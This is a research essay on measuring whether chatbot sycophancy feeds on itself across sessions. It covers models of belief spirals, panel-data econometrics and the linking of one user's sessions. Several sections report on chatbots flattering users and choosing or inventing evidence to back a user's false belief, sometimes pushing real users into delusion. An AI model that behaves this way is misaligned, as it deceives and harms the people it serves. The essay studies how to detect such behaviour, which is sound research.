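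Early wording also predicted later wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such keywords, people who used the word early went on to use it 5.7 to 49.4 times as often as those who didn't. The ratio for an arbitrary letter of the alphabet was only 2.2.

Zhu and colleagues call this priming, and they tried to rule out the simpler explanation that some people are always polite by giving each user a separate baseline in their regression. But whether someone said "please" early on doesn't change for a given user, so the estimate still compares different people, and a habit formed before they ever used a chatbot could produce the same result. Zhu and colleagues accept that their data can't support causal claims.

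The study also leaves out the chatbot's replies, so it can't show whether replies shaped the wording or the wording affected later replies, though both are possible. If Ruth gets warmer answers to confident statements than to questions, she may make a habit of confident statements. Mao and colleagues found that agents saved the same claim far more often when the user presented it as a procedure than as an opinion, so a habit like hers could affect what an agent saves. The most distinctive phrasing in the chat logs came from requests for social and emotional support, where flattery could be especially harmful.

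Users' prompting habits can also weaken when the model changes. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first prompts to the new model differed from the last prompts to the old one about as much as a newcomer's early prompts differ from one another. This complicates detection, because a release can change users' wording in the same week as it changes the model.

The first prompt of a session is the best place to look for what a user has carried over, because none of the chatbot's replies in that session can have influenced it. If Ruth's opening messages go from "Could sales follow the moon?" to "Given the lunar cycle, how much stock should I order?", she seems to have started taking the link for granted. The chatbot may have caused this change, but a book or a friend could have too.

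### A formal model of a belief spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, worked out how far a chatbot could mislead a user who reasons perfectly. A Bayesian is someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Their model has one question with two possible answers. In Ruth's case, the true answer would be that the moon does not affect her sales, and she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

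1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure of the truth, she voices it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever report best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
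4. The user updates her belief. A naive user assumes that every report is honest.

Each report that points to the true answer multiplies the naive user's odds on that answer by 3/2, because such a report is one and a half times as likely if the answer is true as if it is false, and each report that points the other way divides the odds by 3/2. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer, which takes twelve more reports pointing to the false answer than to the true one.

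The feedback is visible in the probability that the next report will point to the truth. If p is the user's current confidence in the truth, this probability is

0.6 × (1 − π) + π × p.

The first term comes from honest replies and the second from sycophantic ones, which support the truth only when the user has just voiced it. The expression falls below one half when p is less than 0.6 − 0.1/π. If the chatbot is sycophantic half the time, that threshold is 40%. A user who drops below it through bad luck is more likely to be pushed further down than back up, while a user who stays above it will tend to learn the truth.

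Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an honest chatbot but significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the simulated users ended up convinced of the false answer. When the researchers replaced the sycophantic replies with randomly invented information that ignored the user's opinion, spirals still occurred, but significantly less often at every value of π above zero. Tailoring replies to the user's opinion therefore does harm beyond that of the false information itself.

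They also tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence, while letting it choose which piece to report, reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. Telling users about sycophancy also helped. An informed user estimates π from the replies while trying to answer the original question, and quickly learns to distrust a chatbot that nearly always agrees. Moderate sycophancy is harder to notice, and spirals remained above the honest baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. With informed users, the chatbot that selected true evidence was more dangerous than the one that invented it, probably because selection leaves fewer statistical traces. Two real cases loosely fit the finding that informed users can still spiral. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect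 their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

The researchers present the 100 rounds as one conversation, but the results would be identical if each round took place in a new chat and the user's beliefs stayed the same in between. The simulated chatbot has no memory, and its reply depends only on the opinion the user has just voiced and on that round's evidence, so only the user's beliefs pass from one round to the next. The model therefore shows that a user's beliefs alone can carry a loop across sessions, without stored memory, custom instructions or any lapse in the user's reasoning.

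Whether it does so in practice depends on factors the model omits. Between sessions, Ruth sees new sales figures and talks to her accountant, which could bring her back above the tipping point. The simulated user gets no outside evidence and never stops asking. Real people may also give a repeated compliment less weight than fresh evidence, or more if they enjoy it. The researchers chose plausible settings but did not fit them to real chats, so the spiral rates are not forecasts.

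*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses equations to model beliefs that shift partly at random, and includes both the chatbot's sycophancy and the user's love of flattery. In this model, a user's opinion may switch between two stable interpretations, one of them delusional. If real beliefs behave like this, a user who settles into the delusional state may stay there after the chatbot stops flattering them. A company could then fix its chatbot, see sycophancy fall in every new session, and still have users whose opening messages assume the false belief is true.

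## Telling a loop from a user who repeats himself

A timeline showing flattery in six of a man's last ten sessions could reflect a loop or his habit of asking for praise, and the two are hard to tell apart. Economists met the same problem in employment records. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) observes that people who have had an accident or lost a job are more likely than others to go through it again, and gives two explanations. Under state dependence, an earlier session changes what happens in a later one, so the chatbot would flatter this man less today if it had not flattered him last week. Under user heterogeneity, lasting differences between users cause the repetition, and past flattery only indicates which users are prone to it.

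A repair is more valuable if flattery in one session makes it more likely in later ones, because preventing one flattering session then prevents some later ones too. Otherwise, it prevents only that one. Heckman's example was a dispute over whether short-term measures against unemployment also lower it in the long run. They can only if being out of work itself makes people more likely to be out of work again.

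### How differences between users imitate a loop

In a hypothetical group of 4,000 users, half show a behaviour in 5% of their sessions and the other half in 45%. There is no loop, so each user's chance of showing the behaviour is the same in every session, whatever happened in the one before. The expected numbers over two successive sessions are as follows.

| | Users with a 5% rate | Users with a 45% rate | All users |
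|---|---|---|---|
| Affected in session 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Affected in session 1 and again in session 2 | 5 | 405 | 410 |
| Unaffected in session 1 | 1,900 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Unaffected in session 1 but affected in session 2 | 95 | 495 | 590 |

Within each group, an affected session makes no difference to the risk of another. In the pooled data, however, the rate is 41% after an affected session (410 of 1,000) and about 20% after an unaffected one (590 of 3,000), so one affected session appears to double the risk. This happens because the prone half accounts for nine in ten of the affected first sessions but just over a third of the unaffected ones. A larger sample wouldn't remove the gap, since data from ten million users would give the same two percentages.

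Heckman explains the difference with urns. In every period, each person draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means the event happens. If the urns hold different mixtures and people always put the ball back, the result is the table above. If all the urns start with the same mixture and each red ball drawn adds more red balls to that person's urn, the result is a loop. He credits Bates and Neyman, who studied accidents in 1951, with showing that individual histories are needed to separate the two explanations and that counts of each person's accidents are not enough.

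His data covered the employment of married women in the United States. Among those aged 45 to 59, roughly 80% worked in all three years studied or in none. When he ignored lasting differences between the women, the estimated effect of recent work on current work was 1.46 on the model's scale. When he allowed for them, it fell to 0.136, and he concluded that the simpler model overstated the effect tenfold. His preferred version gave 0.273, so fivefold may be a fairer summary. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) found a smaller error in survey data on 5,097 Americans, where ignoring lasting differences roughly doubled the apparent state dependence.

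Differences between chatbot users may be large enough to cause errors of this kind. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the differences between light and heavy Copilot users were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users over time, and that future heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. The population changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newcomers had different habits. Comparing all sessions in January with all sessions in June could therefore show a drift that few users went through. Hicke and Tomlinson measured features such as sentence length and task completion, so the ratios for sycophancy could be quite different. Their averages would also hide users who changed in opposite directions.

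### Comparing users with themselves

The usual way to separate the two explanations is a lagged model, which predicts each session from the one before:

y(i,t) = a(i) + r · y(i,t−1) + e(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the score for user i in session t, for example 1 if the chatbot flattered the user and 0 if it did not. The term a(i) is the user's baseline, which captures heterogeneity. The coefficient r measures state dependence, which is how much an affected session raises the probability that the next one is affected. The last term, e(i,t), covers everything else peculiar to that session, such as an unusual question. If r is 0.3 and a user's baseline is 0.07, the chatbot will flatter that user in 7% of sessions that follow an unaffected one and 37% of those that follow an affected one, or 10% of all sessions in the long run.

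Leaving out a(i) produces the error in the table, where the pooled estimate of r is 0.21 but the true value is zero. The obvious remedy is to give each user a separate baseline, called a fixed effect. This is done by subtracting each user's average from their scores, so that each session is compared with that user's own norm.

Measuring each session against the user's own average pushes the estimate too low. Suppose an odd question makes the chatbot unusually flattering in a user's fourth session. That raises the score for session four, but it also raises the user's average, so session five looks less flattering than it was. High scores therefore tend to come before scores that look low. The distortion is large in a history of three sessions, where one session makes up a third of the average, but very small in a history of a hundred.

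Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, derived expressions for this error and showed that adding more people does not remove it if their histories stay the same length. With T sessions per user, the bias is roughly

−(1 + r) / (T − 1).

For r = 0.3 and T = 10, the bias is −1.3/9, or about −0.14, so the analysis would give 0.16 instead of 0.3. *IV and Dynamic Panel Data Models*, a set of course notes, works through a more extreme case with three periods and no true persistence. The estimate is −0.5, which would look like strong evidence that high scores cause low ones.

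In the invented population above, ten sessions per user would give a fixed-effects estimate of about −0.11 and a pooled estimate of 0.21. The first is too low and the second too high, so in simple cases like this the true value lies between them.

Chat histories are often short enough for this to matter. Users in the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied had a median of eight sessions, even after the researchers removed everyone with three or fewer. At that length, a true r of 0.3 would be estimated at about 0.11. A large sample can make such an estimate look more trustworthy than it is, because it shrinks the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged. Fernández-Val and Weidner (2017), in *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models*, calculate that when the bias is as large as the standard error, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value less than 83% of the time.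 With a million users, the standard error would be so much smaller than the bias that the interval would almost certainly miss the true value.

### Corrections for short histories

Restricting the analysis to users with long histories reduces the bias, but these users may differ from those who leave. Most other methods keep the short histories and correct the estimate.

One way to correct the estimate is to use the bias formula to find the true value that would produce it. With ten sessions, a true value of 0.3 would produce an estimate of 0.156, so an estimate of 0.156 is corrected to 0.3. *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models* (Hausman and Pinkovskiy, 2017) presents a more exact version that calculates the bias from the data as a function of r and solves the resulting equation. In the paper's simulations, this version was nearly always less biased and less variable than the existing methods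 tested. But the equation can have several solutions, and choosing between them requires an estimate from another method. For small groups, such as the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' chat-log study, a related correction by Kiviet may be more suitable. *Nickell Bias & LSDVC Correction*, part of the documentation for the statistics library PanelBox, recommends it when there are too few people for methods that rely on large samples.

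The split-panel jackknife corrects the bias without needing a formula for it. *xtlp* (2026), which presents a command for the statistics program Stata, credits the method to Dhaene and Jochmans. The analyst estimates r from the full histories, then separately from the first and second halves. Halving the history roughly doubles the bias, so twice the full estimate minus the average of the two half estimates cancels most of it. In the example, the full histories give 0.156 and the halves about −0.025, so the corrected figure is 0.34, which is slightly above the true value of 0.3 but much closer to it than 0.156. The method assumes the process is the same in both halves, which would be false if the company had replaced the model or launched a memory feature halfway through.

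Arellano and Bond's method, which Hausman and Pinkovskiy used as a comparison, looks at changes from one session to the next, so the fixed baseline cancels out. It then uses scores from earlier sessions to predict the previous change, because the previous change is correlated with the current error. When r is close to 1, old scores predict recent changes poorly and the method underestimates r. Blundell and Bond improved on this by assuming, in effect, that each person's behaviour has already settled at its long-run level when the records begin. When this was false in the simulations, their method overestimated r. The assumption seems a bad fit for chatbot users observed from their first session, since memory starts empty and a loop would make the rate climb from there.

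A linear model of a yes-or-no outcome can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Analysts often use a logit model instead, which keeps probabilities within range, but adding a baseline for every user biases its estimates too. Conditioning on each user's total number of affected sessions can avoid this bias. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* notes that without state dependence, this total is all that is needed to remove a user's baseline from the calculation. So if there is no loop and the user's tendency stays constant, every ordering of the same sessions is equally likely.

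This gives a simple check. If three of a user's ten sessions are affected, chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 pairs of affected sessions back to back. If thousands of such users average clearly more than that, the order of their sessions matters. Zhu and colleagues used the same idea when they shuffled sessions. The check works for short histories because it never estimates anyone's baseline, and it is probably the best place to start. It does not measure the strength of the effect, which still requires one of the models above.

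### When one behaviour leads to another

Each of Ruth's sessions showed a different fault, so her loop calls for a model of several behaviours at once. For a cluster of two behaviours, flattery F and endorsement of a false belief B, the lagged model becomes a pair of equations:

F(i,t) = a(i) + r₁ · F(i,t−1) + c₁ · B(i,t−1) + e(i,t)

B(i,t) = b(i) + r₂ · B(i,t−1) + c₂ · F(i,t−1) + u(i,t)

Each behaviour has its own baseline and error term, and c₁ and c₂ are the cross-lagged effects. For example, c₂ is the amount that flattery in one session adds to the chance of endorsement in the next. If r₁ and r₂ are zero and both cross-lagged effects are 0.3, neither behaviour directly makes itself more likely in the next session. Flattery still raises the chance of flattery two sessions later by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because it makes endorsement more likely in the next session, and endorsement makes flattery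 more likely in the one after.

Psychologists have long used such equations, usually without the baselines, under the name cross-lagged panel model. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) used simulations to show that leaving out the baselines can produce spurious effects when people differ in stable ways. Suppose that in the invented population, flattery and endorsement each occur at 5% in one half of the users and 45% in the other, and that neither influences the other. A model without baselines would still give a cross effect of about 0.18 in both directions.

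Their alternative adds random intercepts, which give each person a lasting level of each behaviour, and the lagged effects apply only to departures from that level. The model estimates how these levels vary and correlate across people, rather than a separate level for each person, so it can avoid the short-history bias if its assumptions about the distribution of the levels are right. Fixed effects would bring the bias back. Chudik, Pesaran and Yang (2016) extended Nickell's result to any predictor that responds to past outcomes, as each behaviour in a cluster may. They found that tests become unreliable unless the number of people is small enough relative to the length of their histories, but chatbot data usually cover many people with short histories.

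Some researchers still defend the older cross-lagged panel model. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports their argument that many psychological theories concern long-lasting differences between people, which random intercepts remove. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects these defences. The random-intercept model is the better starting point for separating loops from repetition because it allows for the lasting differences between users that cause the two to be confused.

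The defenders' argument raises a real difficulty, however, because a loop can create a lasting difference between users. If the line calling Ruth a gifted analyst was in memory before the records began, the intercept may absorb the loop's entire effect, much as the fixed baselines in Mehta and colleagues' model could absorb a long-held belief. Heckman acknowledged the same weakness in his method, which assumes that unmeasured differences between people affect their past choices but do not result from them. He could not test this assumption. Starting each timeline at the user's first session, before anything is in memory, reduces the problem.

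### Loop gain

The coefficient r covers only the next session, but a note can stay in memory for months. Loop gain also counts the affected sessions that the note directly causes later on. For stored memory, a simple version is

loop gain = write probability × later retrievals × added probability per retrieval.

The write probability is the chance that an affected session leaves a note that can carry the behaviour forward. Later retrievals is the number of later sessions in which the chatbot puts that note into the prompt. The last factor is how much each retrieval raises the chance of the behaviour. The earlier estimate from Mao and colleagues' experiment, about 0.19 for each later chat on a related subject, is these three factors multiplied together for a single retrieval.

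The following figures are illustrations rather than measurements. If the write probability is 0.3, the product retrieves the note ten times and each retrieval adds 0.1, the loop gain is 0.3 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.3. Those 0.3 sessions cause another 0.09, and so on, which gives a total of

1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.3) = 1.43

affected sessions, including the original one. Preventing that session would prevent 0.43 others on average. Now suppose that the write probability is 0.5 and that each of 20 retrievals adds 0.12. The loop gain is then 0.5 × 20 × 0.12 = 1.2. Successive rounds grow from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44, the sum has no limit, and the behaviour can sustain itself without any further outside cause.

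Even with a gain of 1.2, most chains would stop, because half of the affected sessions write no note and some notes never change an answer. If each write and each retrieval happens independently, about 84% of the chains that start from one session eventually die out, and the remaining 16% account for the growth. A detector would find a few users with very long runs of affected sessions and many with only one or two. Lasting differences between users can produce the same pattern, so a skewed distribution is not evidence for either explanation.

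The formula assumes that every affected session is equally likely to produce a note, whatever its cause, and that every retrieval adds the same amount, whatever else is in memory. It also assumes that the users with the most retrievals are no more susceptible than others. If frequent users are also more easily flattered, multiplying the averages understates the gain. But two notes with the same compliment probably have less than twice the effect of one, and no probability can exceed 1, so growth must eventually level off. Users may also delete notes or stop using the product.

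A slow loop can be very hard to find with a one-session lag. In the first illustration, an affected session raises the probability for the next one by at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. In the self-sustaining case the maximum is 0.06, which is smaller than the short-history bias at ten sessions. Heckman's regression for this problem used the running total of past events instead of only the latest one. A running total suits a note that stays in memory, although fixed effects would still bias the estimate in short histories.

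### What a loop predicts

A loop should leave three signs that a user with constant habits does not:

- **Order in time.** Affected sessions should follow one another more closely than they would in a random order, and the rate should rise after an affected session rather than before it.
- **Dependence on the carrier.** An affected session should raise the later risk more if it left a note or an edited instruction, and the extra risk should appear in sessions whose input includes that text. This comparison has to be made within each user, because users prone to the behaviour will also collect more notes about it.
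- **A drop when the carrier is removed.** The same request should produce the behaviour less often without the note in the prompt. If the user's habits were the whole explanation, removing the note would change nothing.

A lasting outside cause can produce the same pattern over time as a loop. Suppose a man is going through a divorce, and for ten consecutive sessions out of 50 he wants reassurance that he did nothing wrong. The chatbot gives flattering answers in 45% of those sessions and 5% of the others, and nothing carries over between sessions. Averaged over many such users with the same timing, the rate of flattery is about 30% after a session with flattering answers and 11% after one without. Shuffling the sessions would weaken this pattern, as it would for a loop, and a fixed baseline would not remove it because the crisis is temporary.

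Heckman represents this case with another urn, whose contents change at random over time regardless of which balls the person draws. Past draws still help predict the next one, but older draws help less. He found signs of this among the older women, whose unmeasured influences on employment had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) points out that if the order of events matters, the cause may be state dependence, a passing influence that lasts for several periods, or a change in the person. The corrections for short histories do not solve this problem, because Arellano and Bond's method and Hausman and Pinkovskiy's both assume that the errors in different periods are unrelated. A crisis that lasts ten sessions violates that assumption.

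Session dates help to some extent. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) gives the example of a user who shows signs of distress ten times. Within one conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions it may indicate a more serious problem. A detector that records only the order of the sessions would miss this difference. But dates alone would not show whether the chatbot was making the distress worse or the user was distressed for other reasons.

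A crisis can even make the chatbot's repetition appear to depend on the carrier, because notes about the divorce build up in memory during the same weeks in which the user seeks reassurance. Comparing sessions that open with similar requests would partly correct for this. But if the returning user is himself the carrier, his opening message is part of the loop, and matching on it would hide the effect the detector is meant to find.

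Removing the carrier is a much stronger test, and a later section describes how to do it. But nobody can remove a user's beliefs to run this test, so loops that users carry themselves will remain the hardest to tell apart from events in their lives.

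## Linking one person's sessions

Every method in the previous section assumes that the sessions on a timeline belong to one person. Linkage, which joins one person's sessions into a timeline, can mistakenly treat two people as one (a false merge) or one person as two (a false split). Some of these errors only weaken the evidence for a loop, but others can create evidence of a loop where none exists.

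### Four ways to recognise a returning user

An account login is the best identifier for most purposes, because the provider attaches each chat to the account even when the person changes phones or networks. It doesn't cover people who chat without signing in, which ChatGPT has allowed since April 2024.

A chatbot website can link some of one person's logged-out chats with a cookie, a short piece of text that the site stores in the browser and reads on the next visit. Other companies with code on the page may also receive the cookie. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) searched the traffic of chatbot websites for cookies, email addresses and internal user identifiers sent to such companies.

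Browsers also send request headers, which include the browser version and the languages the user accepts. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that these headers rarely change because they usually depend on the device. But two people with the same phone and settings may send identical headers.

The last identifier is the IP address from which a request arrives. Public datasets usually replace it with a hash, a code meant to conceal the address while staying the same each time that address appears. WildChat, a public collection of chats from a free service that required no account, includes hashed addresses and two request headers. The address can be unreliable even within a single conversation. Zhao and colleagues had to relax the address match when assembling messages into conversations because some users' addresses changed partway through.

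| Identifier | Who can use it | What splits one person | What merges several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account login | The provider | A second account, logged-out chats | A shared account |
| Cookie | The provider, and companies that receive it | Clearing cookies, another browser or device | A shared browser |
| Request headers | The provider, and researchers if it releases them | A new device, a browser update | Identical devices and settings |
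| Hashed network address | The provider, and anyone with a dataset that includes it | A new network or a changed address | A shared home or office network |

### Sessions missing from an account's timeline

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on OpenAI's own data, but its main sample of about 1.1 million conversations excludes logged-out users, deleted chats, people who opted out of model training, people who gave an age under 18, and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions may be reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but they could cause a study of loops to miss some of the most serious cases, such as a user who deleted a long argument with the chatbot out of embarrassment.

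Sampling conversations at random also leaves gaps in people's timelines. If researchers keep one conversation in ten, they keep both conversations in only about one in a hundred adjacent pairs. Sampling people and keeping all their conversations avoids this. Hicke and Tomlinson drew both kinds of sample from Copilot. The first took roughly 1,000 conversations from each day to describe the population. The second took all 812,650 conversations of 11,905 chosen users over six months, and only this one can show what followed a particular session.

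Temporary chats leave a different gap. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they stay out of the user's history, although the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The user can choose a personalised version, which may draw on existing memories and custom instructions but does not create or update memories. Notebookcheck (2026) traces this option to release notes of 27 and 28 August 2026. When OpenAI launched memory in 2024, temporary chats did not use it.

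An old saved memory note can affect a temporary chat that is missing from the timeline. The chat can't write a new note, but it can still change what the user believes. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat and may start to influence memory, so a detector would need the dates of both the conversation and the saving.

If a user deletes a chat, the timeline can show its effects without showing what caused them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a deleted chat is scheduled for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats already separated from the account. But memories taken from the chat may remain. If Ruth deleted her first session, her timeline would start with the letter to the traders' association, and the chatbot would seem to have praised her from the start.

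A missing session also makes the sessions before and after it look consecutive. In the lagged model, a true r of 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 across a gap of one session. If a fifth of recorded pairs have such a gap, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.09, or about 0.26. The loss is smaller when the carrier is a note that stays in memory for months.

### One person with two memories

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that account switching was rolling out to the iOS and Android apps. A user can stay signed in to two accounts at once, and each keeps its own chats, memory, settings and subscription. OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile* says that the feature also works on the web, that a person can have more than two accounts, and that creating a second one is free. A user can export old chats and upload the file to another account,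 but OpenAI warns that this does not transfer memories or custom instructions.

The right unit of analysis therefore depends on the carrier. Stored memory and custom instructions belong to an account, so the account is the right unit for them, whoever is typing. OpenAI says memories cannot be transferred to another user, even within the same business workspace. But if Ruth's husband borrows her account, the line about her gift for analysis may affect the advice he gets. People keep their beliefs when they switch accounts, so detecting a loop carried by the user requires sessions from all of that person's accounts.

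Comparing one person's two accounts could help to separate these carriers. If the chatbot flatters Ruth in the account that holds the old note but not in her new one, stored memory is the likelier explanation. If it flatters her in both, the way she asks may be the cause. The comparison is poorly controlled, because people often keep one account for work and another for private life. A detector also can't assume that two accounts on one device have the same owner, since a couple may share a tablet.

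Even a provider with a strong reason to connect accounts can fail to do so. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that in June 2025 the company had banned an account belonging to the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered this person's second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. People who want to avoid detection are unusually hard to link, so the case is weak evidence of the error rate for ordinary users. But it shows that false splits can be most likely among the people a safety team most needs to follow.

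### The WildChat procedure

Researchers outside the companies usually have to make do with weaker identifiers. Hicke and Tomlinson used the expanded version of the public dataset, WildChat-4.8M, and treated each hashed network address as one user. To remove addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, they applied two filters:

1. They dropped any hash associated with more than three countries, more than three states or more than three languages.
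2. They dropped any hash with more than 161 conversations, the largest number reached by at least ten hashes.

This removed 3,099 hashes and about 677,000 conversations, and left 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 hashes. A hash with n conversations has n − 1 adjacent pairs, so the total number of pairs is the number of conversations minus the number of hashes, or about 692,000. At least 62% of the hashes must have only one conversation, so they can't contribute to any estimate of what happens in the next conversation.

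By the same arithmetic, the filters removed under 0.2% of the hashes and about a fifth of the conversations, but roughly half of the adjacent pairs. Much of this was probably worth removing, since a hash with thousands of conversations is likely to be an office or a program. But the cap also excludes the heaviest individual users, with whom a loop would have had the most time to develop. The person with 984 conversations in Moore and colleagues' chat logs would have been excluded if all 984 had come from one address.

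Some false merges also pass both filters, such as when a family shares a connection, speaks one language and chats moderately. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing these chats, describes a harder case. Several entries from one address contained personal information about people seeking visas, and the user appeared to work for an immigration firm. Even if a single employee wrote them all, the timeline would mix many clients' circumstances, and a change in the chatbot's tone might reflect only a change of client.

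In the full dataset, 39% of conversations began with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, which suggests that people were running automated jobs through the chatbot. A script that sends the same request all day will get similar answers each time, which would look like a user persisting in the same behaviour. Most of the largest batches came after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson limited their main analysis to earlier chats.

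They identified Copilot users by account logins and cookies, which they consider far more reliable. Logins link a person's sessions across devices, and cookies help link them when there is no login. They found weaker differences between light and heavy users in WildChat than in Copilot, and suspect poor linkage is part of the reason. Microsoft could check this by applying the hashed-address rule to Copilot chats, if it has kept the addresses, and counting how often the result disagrees with the logins.

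In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule for WildChat, treating two chats as coming from the same user only if the hashed address and both request headers matched. This rule separates a couple who use different phones on the same connection, but it also counts one person who uses a phone and a laptop as two users.

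They also tested whether the prompts' text could reveal who wrote them. Using numerical representations of the text, they could recognise at least one later conversation for up to about 10% of known WildChat users, at a setting that wrongly accepted 10% of unknown users. The figure was 50% to 75% for programmers using coding agents, but there were only about 30 of them. In one WildChat example, the method matched two conversations five months apart among more than 40,000 candidates.

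Matching sessions by wording is too weak to repair many broken timelines in ordinary chats. It is also circular, because joining sessions with similar wording produces timelines in which wording seems stable, and it may lose users when their behaviour changes. A detector therefore can't use those timelines as independent evidence of persistence.

### How false merges weaken an association

Suppose C is the true covariance between the scores of adjacent sessions, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. If a share m of the linked pairs joins two unrelated people, those pairs have a covariance of zero. When both kinds of pair have the same average scores, the measured covariance is

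(1 − m) × C + m × 0 = (1 − m) × C.

The spread of the scores does not change, so the pooled estimate of r shrinks in the same proportion. In the invented population of 4,000 users, it would fall from 0.21 to 0.17 if one pair in five joined strangers. An analyst who knew m could correct for this by dividing the estimate by 1 − m, but Hicke and Tomlinson give no estimate of m for WildChat.

The formula depends on the people in a false pair being unrelated, which is often only roughly true. Students on one campus network may ask for help with the same assignment, and everyone who used ChatGPT in the last week of April 2025 got the same sycophantic model. In both cases, the sessions would be correlated even though no carrier connects them. Subtracting each week's average score corrects for the sycophantic model but not for the shared assignment.

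### When a shared account looks like a loop

The shrinkage applies to a pooled comparison. In a model with a baseline for each user, a false merge can have the opposite effect, because two people who share a timeline get a single baseline and the difference between them can look like a loop.

Suppose two flatmates share an account equally. The chatbot flatters one of them in 45% of his sessions and the other in 5% of hers, whatever happened in the session before. If each new session is equally likely to belong to either of them, the chance of flattery is 25%, whether or not the account's previous session contained it. But people tend to use an account several times in a row. If the same person has the next session 90% of the time, the chance of flattery is about 38% after a session with flattery and 21% after one without.

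The difference of 0.17 would look like state dependence, although the true r is zero. If s is the probability that the next session belongs to the same person, the false effect in this example is

(2s − 1) × 0.21.

It disappears when s is one half and becomes negative when the flatmates usually alternate. A longer history does not help, because the account's baseline stays at 25% while the person behind it changes. Shuffling the sessions would also mislead the analyst, because their order matters here. The problem resembles the temporary crisis in the previous section, except that here the user changes.

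One remedy is to give each device on the account its own baseline. OpenAI has at least some of the information this requires, since the security history it introduced in September 2026 shows users the time, location and device details of sign-ins, though some of these may be approximate or missing. If the apparent loop disappears with separate baselines, it is plausible that several people share the account, or that one person uses a laptop for work and a phone for comfort. Neither would be a loop.

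Flatmates who share a chatbot account also share its stored memory. If the chatbot flatters one of them, it may save a note that leads it to flatter the other. This is a real effect of memory, and an analyst who discarded every shared account would miss it. The order of the sessions can't distinguish this effect from a false loop, which appears only because two people's sessions were treated as one person's. The analyst therefore has to check whether the note was in the prompt and how the chatbot responds without it.

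### What false splits hide

The argument that linking errors make results conservative is sound when the aim is to recognise someone, but it does not fully apply to loops. *PromptPrint* (2026), a study of whether people's prompts can identify them, argues that its results are conservative because errors from shared and changing addresses make identification harder. Pham and colleagues say much the same about users whom their rule splits. A false split that happens at random may also seem the safer error because it loses a pair but leaves the others intact.

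One reason is that splits shorten histories, which increases the bias Nickell described. With a true r of 0.3, a fixed-effects estimate from 20 sessions is about 0.23. Splitting each history into two of ten sessions lowers the estimate to 0.16. This error is at least predictable, and the corrections for short histories can remove much of it.

Splitting one person's sessions across identities also makes long-time users look like newcomers. Suppose the chatbot flatters genuine newcomers in 5% of sessions and long-time users in 15%. If 30% of the apparent newcomers have used the product for months, the measured rate for newcomers is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%. Flattery then appears to rise by seven percentage points with experience instead of ten. If the chatbot's memory of these long-time users did not carry over to their new identities, their rate may be lower than 15%, but they still bring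 whatever they learned from the chatbot.

Copilot's better identifiers reduce this problem but don't solve it. The data did not mark each user's first conversation, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded anyone who had chatted in the first three months and assumed that most users who appeared later were new. A regular user who never signed in would have counted as new if he cleared his cookies in April. A study of loops would then treat any beliefs he had formed in earlier chats as ones he brought from outside.

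The behaviour under study can also split a person's timeline. If Ruth tires of hearing the chatbot praise her gift for analysis and opens a second account, her first timeline ends as though she had stopped using the chatbot. When the second begins, she already treats the lunar cycle as fact, and nothing in that timeline links the belief to the chatbot.

### How much linkage each question needs

If an identifier has a 5% chance of breaking between one session and the next, independently each time, it keeps 95% of adjacent pairs together but only 63% of ten-session histories and 0.6% of hundred-session ones. An identifier that is good enough for studying adjacent sessions can therefore be useless for studying long histories.

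Two adjacent sessions are enough to check whether a note written in one chat entered the prompt of the next and whether the answer repeated it. An analyst can link these sessions with a strict rule, such as requiring the same hashed IP address and headers within a day, because missing some true pairs matters less than linking different people. But pairs alone aren't enough to distinguish a loop from a lasting difference between users. That requires a longer history or an experiment.

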